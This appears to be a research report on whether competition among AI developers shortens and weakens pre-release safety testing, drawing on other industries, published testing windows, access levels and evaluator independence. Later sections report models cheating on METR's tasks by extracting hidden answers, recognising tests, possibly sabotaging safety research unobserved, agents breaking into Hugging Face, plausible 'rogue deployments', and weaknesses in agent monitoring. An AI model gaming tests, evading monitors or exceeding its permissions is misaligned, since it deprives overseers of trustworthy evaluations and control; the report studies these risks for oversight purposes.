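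The researchers also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some players always chose Safe, some always chose Unsafe, and others started with one or the other and then copied their opponent's last move. The simulation roughly reproduced the differences between the three groups. But the researchers picked these strategies after seeing how people had played, and the simulation fitted best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little evidence of its own.

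### Scientists racing to publish

The experiment did not compare more competition with less, but evidence from other industries does. The closest parallel to a developer deciding when to release a model may come from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, and the longer a team works on it, the greater the risk that another team will publish first. The field also has objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail in the experimental data.

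Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how often other researchers would cite work on it. Proteins with high predicted citations were about 60% more likely to attract rival teams at the same time. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner than those of less promising proteins, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality (a standard deviation measures how much structures typically differ). The differences are big enough to matter in practice, because drug designers need detailed structures and about 35% of those from ordinary laboratories fall short of a commonly suggested threshold.

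Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups. These groups have less reason to race, because their job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty were the only cause, quality would fall equally in both as proteins became more important. It fell in both, but by 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories, which also sped up by about four months more. These differences are probably the best estimates of the effect of competition, though they may be slightly low if the structural-genomics groups also care somewhat about being first.

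They also ran a randomised survey, which the AI race experiment could have used as a model. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival team was probably working on the same thing, and others that probably nobody was. The 309 respondents expected to spend 11 months on the project if they had a rival and 17 months if they didn't. Those with a rival also said they would do fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but a score that combined six kinds of check was only 3.4% lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered. These are answers about imaginary projects from the minority who replied, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check. Even so, expected time fell much more than checking did, which suggests that halving the time for AI testing may not halve the amount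 of testing, because people can drop other work first.

Like these scientists, an AI developer decides for itself when its work is ready and may gain less by coming second. Hill and Stein found that later teams in biology made up about three quarters of the lost quality by replacing poor structures with better ones. These teams usually had to repeat the experiment from scratch, which has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also correct a model after release, but the model may already have caused harm by then.

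### Garages and credit-rating agencies

In the race to determine protein structures, the competitors checked their own work. Competition can also affect outside testers whose customers are the companies or people they test.

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves most of them to private garages. The state fixes the price of a test, but a garage can earn much more from servicing and repairing the same car for years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, a station passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have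 failed.

Garages cluster in cities, where cars may differ from those elsewhere, so the researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area. They also used two other methods to separate the effect of competition from other explanations.

One analysis covered 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These stations did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby.

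The other was a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also clears indicators that are set again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made faults harder to hide this way. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern.

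The first rival had about three times the average effect, and further rivals added to it up to about the sixth. This fits the formal race models, which agree more on the danger of having any competition at all than on the danger of each extra competitor. New stations also responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting prices, which were fixed.

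Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found a similar problem among the agencies that rate how likely companies are to repay their debts. The companies pay for these ratings and want high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. The researchers could therefore compare changes in the older agencies' ratings across industries and exclude trends that affected all of them.

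When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When each company was compared only with itself over time, the figure was about one in nine and the evidence was weaker. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

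Competition is the most likely cause, although the evidence is less convincing than a randomised comparison. Fitch did not expand at random, and it might have done best in industries where ratings were already poor or defaults were hard to predict. However, ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, and its share did not track the growth of borrowing or most measures of profitability. The researchers also got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 position.

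Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An agency can lose a customer now by giving an accurate rating, while the trust it earns brings in business only later. That trust is worth less if rivals will take a share of the later business anyway. Bonds can take 10 or 20 years to mature, so overly generous ratings may also go unnoticed for a long time. Feedback on tests for rare AI catastrophes is even slower, because a tester could be wrong about the risk for years before anything happened.

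In both of these cases, though, the testers were competing with one another. Frontier developers do much of their safety testing themselves, and outside evaluators depend on them for access to models. The results therefore apply better to a future market in which developers choose and pay their auditors than to a developer rushing its own tests. Such a market might work best if its auditors, like some of the stations, had no customers to lose, for example because a regulator assigned them.

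Carmakers are more like AI developers because they compete to sell the product whose safety is in question. Here too, buyers cared more about the car than about its exhaust. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions data carmakers could not distort by making cars behave differently in laboratory tests. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers, and they found more cheating where competition was stronger.

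### When competition improves quality

Competition often makes products better. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that car dealers with more rivals keep more cars in stock, because customers who can't find the right car will go elsewhere. In a sense, the New York garages also gave customers better service, since their customers wanted to pass.

Competition doesn't always make rating agencies worse. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the only existing agency. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them, at least indirectly, and soon find out whether they were right. In a theory by the economist Johannes Hörner, competition can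 make a company more concerned for its reputation, because disappointed customers can switch to a competitor.

The example of Alder and Birch, the imaginary AI companies that both hurried their tests, shows how this could work for safety. Suppose that buyers can see which company tested its model fully, and that enough of them prefer that model to move 2 units of profit from the hurrying company to the careful one. A company that hurries alone then earns 4 instead of 6, less than the 5 that each earns if both test fully. A company that tests fully alone earns 2 instead of nothing, more than the 1 that each earns if both hurry. Competition for customers therefore makes full testing more profitable for each company, whatever the other does.

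Competition's effect on AI safety should therefore depend on the kind of risk. A business that uses an AI system to write software will notice if it deletes files or makes up test results, and can switch to a rival, so competition should reduce failures like these. The same business cannot detect a one-in-a-million catastrophic failure in advance, and it would suffer little of the harm if the model helped a stranger plan an attack. It might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards sometimes got in the way of ordinary work.

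Published test results could help buyers with the first of these problems, if buyers trusted the tester. The results would do less about harm to strangers, because buyers would have little reason to act on them, just as drivers in New York had little reason to look for a stricter garage.

The other industries are also a poor guide to how large any effect would be. New York has thousands of garages, and few people would notice if one became more lenient. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and journalists, governments and rivals watch them closely, which might make them more careful. But New York law also specifies how to test a car, and inspectors could check whether a garage had followed it. AI testers agree much less on what a proper test is, so a company could reduce its testing without breaking any rule.

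## How long outside testers get before a release

The number of days testers get with an AI model is easier to agree on than what counts as a proper test. The best-known claim about testing time is still the Financial Times report of April 2025 that OpenAI had cut it from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, the report's eight sources were describing the time given to both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. One current tester called the cut "reckless", City AM reports. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models.

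The eight sources were anonymous, but system cards and testers' own reports sometimes give dates, which offer a way to check the story.

### The published testing windows

A testing window is the period in which an outside evaluator can test a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), the blogger miclchen listed the windows that companies and evaluators had made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it and warned readers to check the original documents. Two entries match reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table gives the other windows up to April 2026 as miclchen quotes them, and later ones from METR's own summaries. The last column converts each window into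 working days, ignoring public holidays.

| Month | Model | Outside tester | Time reported | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
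| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing | 15 to 20 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release | 5 at most |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
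| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | No length given | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Findings dated 23 September, published 9 November | – |

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The British institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of that minimum, and METR (2026) had ten days for Claude Mythos 5.1, or half. Only the testing period for GPT-5 reaches 20 days, and only if we count every working day between METR's first access and the release.

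These periods cover only outside testing. Developers also test their own models, possibly for longer, so Claude Opus 4.6 may have been tested for more than three days in total. A minor update may also need less than the 20 days. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators that miclchen also quotes, gives the same figure but applies it to "substantially novel systems".

### Did months become days?

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, which is close to the six months in the Financial Times story. Outside testers got early versions of GPT-4o at the beginning of March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May, and kept testing until late June. By that September, METR had six days with o1-preview. These cases give some support to the story's claim that testing time fell from months to days, but the fall happened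 well before the story appeared.

But the months and the six days are not directly comparable, because the months cover a whole programme involving many experts, while the six days are one organisation's access to one model. OpenAI did not state how long any one expert had GPT-4. It is fairer to compare only METR's access periods for OpenAI's models, which went from six days to seven, then to about three weeks for o3 and for GPT-5, and back down to ten days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These periods are short and uneven, but they do not steadily decline.

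METR published its report on o3 five days after the Financial Times story and complained of having "only three weeks", which was much longer than the story described. Both accounts could be right, because other testers, or OpenAI's own staff, may have had less time than METR. Four months later, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Competition continued during those months, so it can't be the only thing that determines how long testers get, and the bad publicity may have helped.

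The British institute's testing periods for Anthropic's models look more like a decline. They lasted at most a week, then eight days, then three working days. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic described the arrangement for the first as "fairly short notice".

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, the same as it had for Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, so there is no sign that Anthropic shortened testing to avoid releasing second. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have settled the dates before it knew of OpenAI's plans.

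### The windows nobody published

The table leaves out most of the industry. Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, and miclchen could list only those with a stated or approximate length. Google appears once, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, when testers had "a number of weeks". The table also omits the worst cases, models that no outsider tested, because they have no testing time to report.

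It is hard to know which way this biases the evidence. A company might keep quiet about an embarrassingly short window, or it might not think an ordinary one worth mentioning. Contracts may also limit what testers disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its agreements with testers, which require written approval before testers publish work on unreleased models. The agreements also make their own terms confidential, and those could well include the length of access. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A tester with less standing than METR might still hesitate to complain in public.

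### Access and working time

A tester can have a model for two weeks and spend much less than that usefully testing it. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually detailed:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early version of the model.
- On 7 November it received a second version.
- On 11 November it learned that the second version was the final one.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version's results, and that it should ideally run the tests again.
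- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected the results in its published report after the bug notice, except those it clearly labels as coming from the early version. It had nine working days of access, which it describes as two weeks, but only about two days between the notice and its preliminary report. The earlier days were still useful because METR used an early version to find faulty tasks in its own test suite. But a system card that gave only the length of access would make the evaluation look much less rushed than it was.

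Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than the twelve days between the first version and the launch. It gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop.

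Technical limits can further reduce how much testing gets done before a release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described testers who share a single connection to a model with other groups. They soon reach the connection's usage cap, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have.

Outside testing sometimes ends long before the release, which gives the developer time to act on the findings. METR (2026) reached its conclusions on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later. But the developer may keep changing the model after testing ends, and METR had tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls an early one.

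### Whether testers still need weeks

OpenAI reasonably argued in its reply to the Financial Times that testing can take less time now that much of it is automated. The experts who tested GPT-4 typed questions and judged the answers, which takes months to do well. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set AI agents to work on 170 tasks, and a tester with enough computing power can run many tasks at once.

Automation saves less time than this suggests because people still have to check the results. In the same evaluation, software flagged 27 runs in which the model might have cheated. METR's staff reviewed them by hand and concluded that it had cheated in 14. People also have to invent new tests when a model outgrows the old ones, as Apollo's experience shows. Being able to run a thousand tasks at once also doesn't help a tester who has reached a usage cap.

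A better argument for short windows is that outsiders can test successive versions during training, then use the last week only to confirm that nothing important has changed. METR did something like this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already assessed GPT-5, so it mainly asked whether the new model was a small step beyond it. This approach should work well for small steps, but badly for a big jump in ability because earlier results would be a poor guide. The best measure would then be the total time outsiders spent on a model and its close relatives, which companies do not usually publish.

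More time would not settle every question. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) concluded that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether training is merely teaching models to evade a company's monitoring. Establishing that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Even so, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They did not say which companies or models they meant, and METR's testing windows that September were somewhat longer than that. Still, they have direct experience, and some of them probably work on models whose windows never became public.

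Axios attributed the reduced testing time to the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing power. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". On this view, competition gives a company a reason to hurry, but testers lose time because they have no right to it, and a company without rivals could also refuse them time.

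### Governments in the queue

Government testers also depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the White House to draw up a framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials had finished it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework invites companies to take part before a release but does not compel them.

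Sources told Politico that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models released on 22 September with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

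If the reports are right, the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and none with Claude Opus 5.5, and the immediate reason was a government's request. Competition may also have contributed, but this is a guess, because neither company explained its decision. If each country's testers needed ten working days, they would finish in two weeks working at the same time, or four weeks working one after the other. A company in no hurry could wait the four weeks, but one with a rival launching on the same day would be tempted to release as soon as the American testers had finished.

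### A minimum wait before internal use

All these windows end at public release, which many evaluators now think is the wrong deadline. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that before release, a company's staff can misuse a model, a thief can steal it, and the model itself can do harm during internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a pre-release test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

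annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, therefore proposes a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new model itself. The company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days after that, the company could use this version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could grant exceptions in emergencies.

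Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. The opening figure of ten calendar days includes only six to eight working days, well below the European 20 working days. But the wait would bind every company, so none would fall behind a rival by observing it.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period without such a law. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic committed itself to 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributed the difference to pressure on companies to keep up in the race. This is plausible, since in the race models, too, a company would accept a long delay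 if everyone shared it but only a short one alone. However, Amodei also said that the period may grow, and a company might start with a short wait to find out how it works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks that companies can counteract it by setting an example that others come under pressure to follow.

Anthropic's wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI improves AI, so it gives testers more time only if the company gives them access during the wait. It may not slow that cycle much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep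 using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

Two other proposals concern models that companies use internally before releasing them to the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. In that time, users would find problems that testers had missed. But each extra day of testing before the release would also delay the successor by a day, giving companies a new reason to keep testing short unless the rule also set a minimum testing period.

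## What hurried or restricted testing can miss

A minimum testing period would give testers time with a model, but they could still run a poor test. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, a tester has to get the model to show the most it can do, which researchers call elicitation. This takes skill, because a model may fail with one set of instructions and software tools and succeed with another. The tester also needs enough attempts to notice an ability that appears only occasionally, and suitable access, such as a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Other people should be able to repeat the test from a published description, and the tester should be free to report an unwelcome result.

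The way testers draw out a model's abilities can by itself greatly change a test result. One factor is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In one test of AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the company's standard one. An outside tester with only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

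### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who make 20 independent attempts have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing it fail every time and missing the ability.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
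| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A 5% success rate is dangerous because an attacker can also keep trying, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Poor elicitation makes the ability even easier to miss. If it halves the success rate to 2.5%, the chance that 20 attempts all fail rises to 60%. The attempts may also not be independent, since 20 attempts with the same badly worded instructions could all fail for the same reason.

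Anthropic varied the number of attempts with the test. Claude Opus 4.6 got 30 attempts at each task in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, 30 attempts have a 79% chance of including at least one success. Anthropic averaged most of its general capability scores over five runs, which is reasonable for an average over hundreds of problems. But five attempts at a single dangerous task would have a 77% chance of missing an ability with the same 5% success rate.

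If computing costs and usage caps allow, a tester can make all these attempts at once, so even a short testing window can include many attempts.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers, each including everything in the level before it.

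| Level | What testers get | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, basic information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and a rough idea of dangerous abilities |
| AL2, "grey-box" | The right to train the model further on their own data, the probabilities behind its answers, and details of the developer's own tests | Abilities that safety training hides, more exact success rates, and weak points in safeguards |
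| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings, the developer's complete test reports, and more than 20 business days | Dangerous behaviour that never shows in the answers, and errors in the developer's safety claims |

The probabilities available at AL2 help when testers can make too few attempts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can see that a dangerous answer has a probability of 5% does not have to keep running the prompt until that answer appears. This helps most with short answers, because a model can complete a long task in many different ways.

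Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, one whose internals the developer keeps private. They based the access levels on earlier research, expert discussions and the European code. They did not compare results from teams given different access to the same model, so nobody knows how many dangerous abilities a tester at AL1 would miss.

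Testers also need more time when they have more access. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat failed runs. Hundreds of pages of internal results are of little use to testers who receive them in the last week before a launch.

Developers have several reasons to restrict testers' access, and only some depend on competition. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and design to rivals, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Even without rivals, a company would worry about criminals stealing the model or learning how to get around its safeguards, and it would need to assign staff to help the testers.

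### Tests without a firm result

In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Apollo thought that good behaviour in its existing tests would prove little. To formally assess the model, Apollo would have needed experiments that overcame this problem, which is difficult even without time pressure. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a summary stating that Apollo's work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably behaves as its developer intends.

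Models would recognise tests even if only one company built them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recommends countering this by giving outside testers the developers' own tools, including ways to alter a model's internal state so that it mistakes the test for real use. Apollo would benefit from the change because it does such testing, but its argument does not depend on that. Competition may have made Anthropic less willing to wait for Apollo's experiments. The company called its own safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had attempted, and released the model without Apollo's verdict.

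In its three working days, Britain's AI Security Institute found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. It warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident of not being caught. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a good chance of seeing sabotage that occurs once in 1,000, and no number of attempts would reveal it in a model that waited until it was sure nobody was watching.

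METR had a different problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

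| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores OpenAI had provided.

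METR did not blame a lack of time, and OpenAI had given it the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. Part of the problem was the test. According to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results could change the estimate a lot. Harder tasks are slow and expensive to build. A race makes this worse if new models arrive faster than new tests, much as capabilities advance faster than safeguards in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

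Anthropic had also run short of hard tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, and its AI research scores had roughly reached the thresholds below which the company could simply rule out the next level of danger. Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Even if one employee in ten had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them 19% of the time.

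METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from the same month, which also relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Asking more employees would have taken little time, so haste does not obviously explain the weak survey.

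The most direct evidence that haste affected testing comes from a short passage in the same system card. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could have used this work to hide what it could do. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not say why the schedule was so tight, though competition is a likely reason.

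### Evidence that readers cannot check

A developer may test a model well but describe the test badly. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their tests of whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. They compared one report from each company, all from spring 2025, with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that McCaslin and others had written after consulting experts inside and outside the industry.

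When each of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary is scored by the best description of any test, the companies fully met eight, partly met another eight and missed seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of how it elicited the model's capabilities, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion. Descriptions of individual tests scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another, while Anthropic never got above 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind never above 5 of 19.

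A missing detail can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. That version asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the difference between them. OpenAI stated which version it had used but did not explain how this could affect the results, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

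Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it already matched or beat experts.

Commercial secrecy explains few of these gaps, because each company published some details that the others left out, which showed that those details could be public. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed and may not have known what outsiders wanted. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report in the industry was probably less detailed.

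Secrecy had a much larger effect on a later assessment. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

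Readers can't judge for themselves which figure is best. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It may have wanted to protect its lead, or to avoid helping others do dangerous research faster. Either way, Anthropic cited other developers as its reason for withholding evidence.

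### Testers who depend on the companies they test

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*. Unlike the New York garages, it therefore has no paying customers who could take their money elsewhere. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and they also let it use their models for free in its research.

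Companies' right to review what testers publish also limits the testers' independence. OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. It didn't, but METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. METR described that evaluation as preliminary and based partly on five tasks.

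A trial in early 2026 gave METR much more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored them. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR assessed each company at a set time rather than before a particular launch, so no release date cut the work short. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down.

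Four rival companies agreed to this trial in the middle of a race, which suggests that competition doesn't always reduce scrutiny. But each company could have left without METR telling anyone, and could remove private information from the report. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

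It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. This probably made it easier for all of them to take part, but it left customers without the information they would need to reward the most careful one. The lack of comparisons also makes the trial less useful for finding out whether companies under more competitive pressure take more risks.

METR has still published findings that companies would not have chosen. Besides criticising Anthropic's staff survey, it wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models from July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a good deal of other data, without which it would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

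### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester who connects to a model over the internet can't see whether the developer's own monitoring works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees in similar roles.

In a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR staff member attacked part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses, according to METR.

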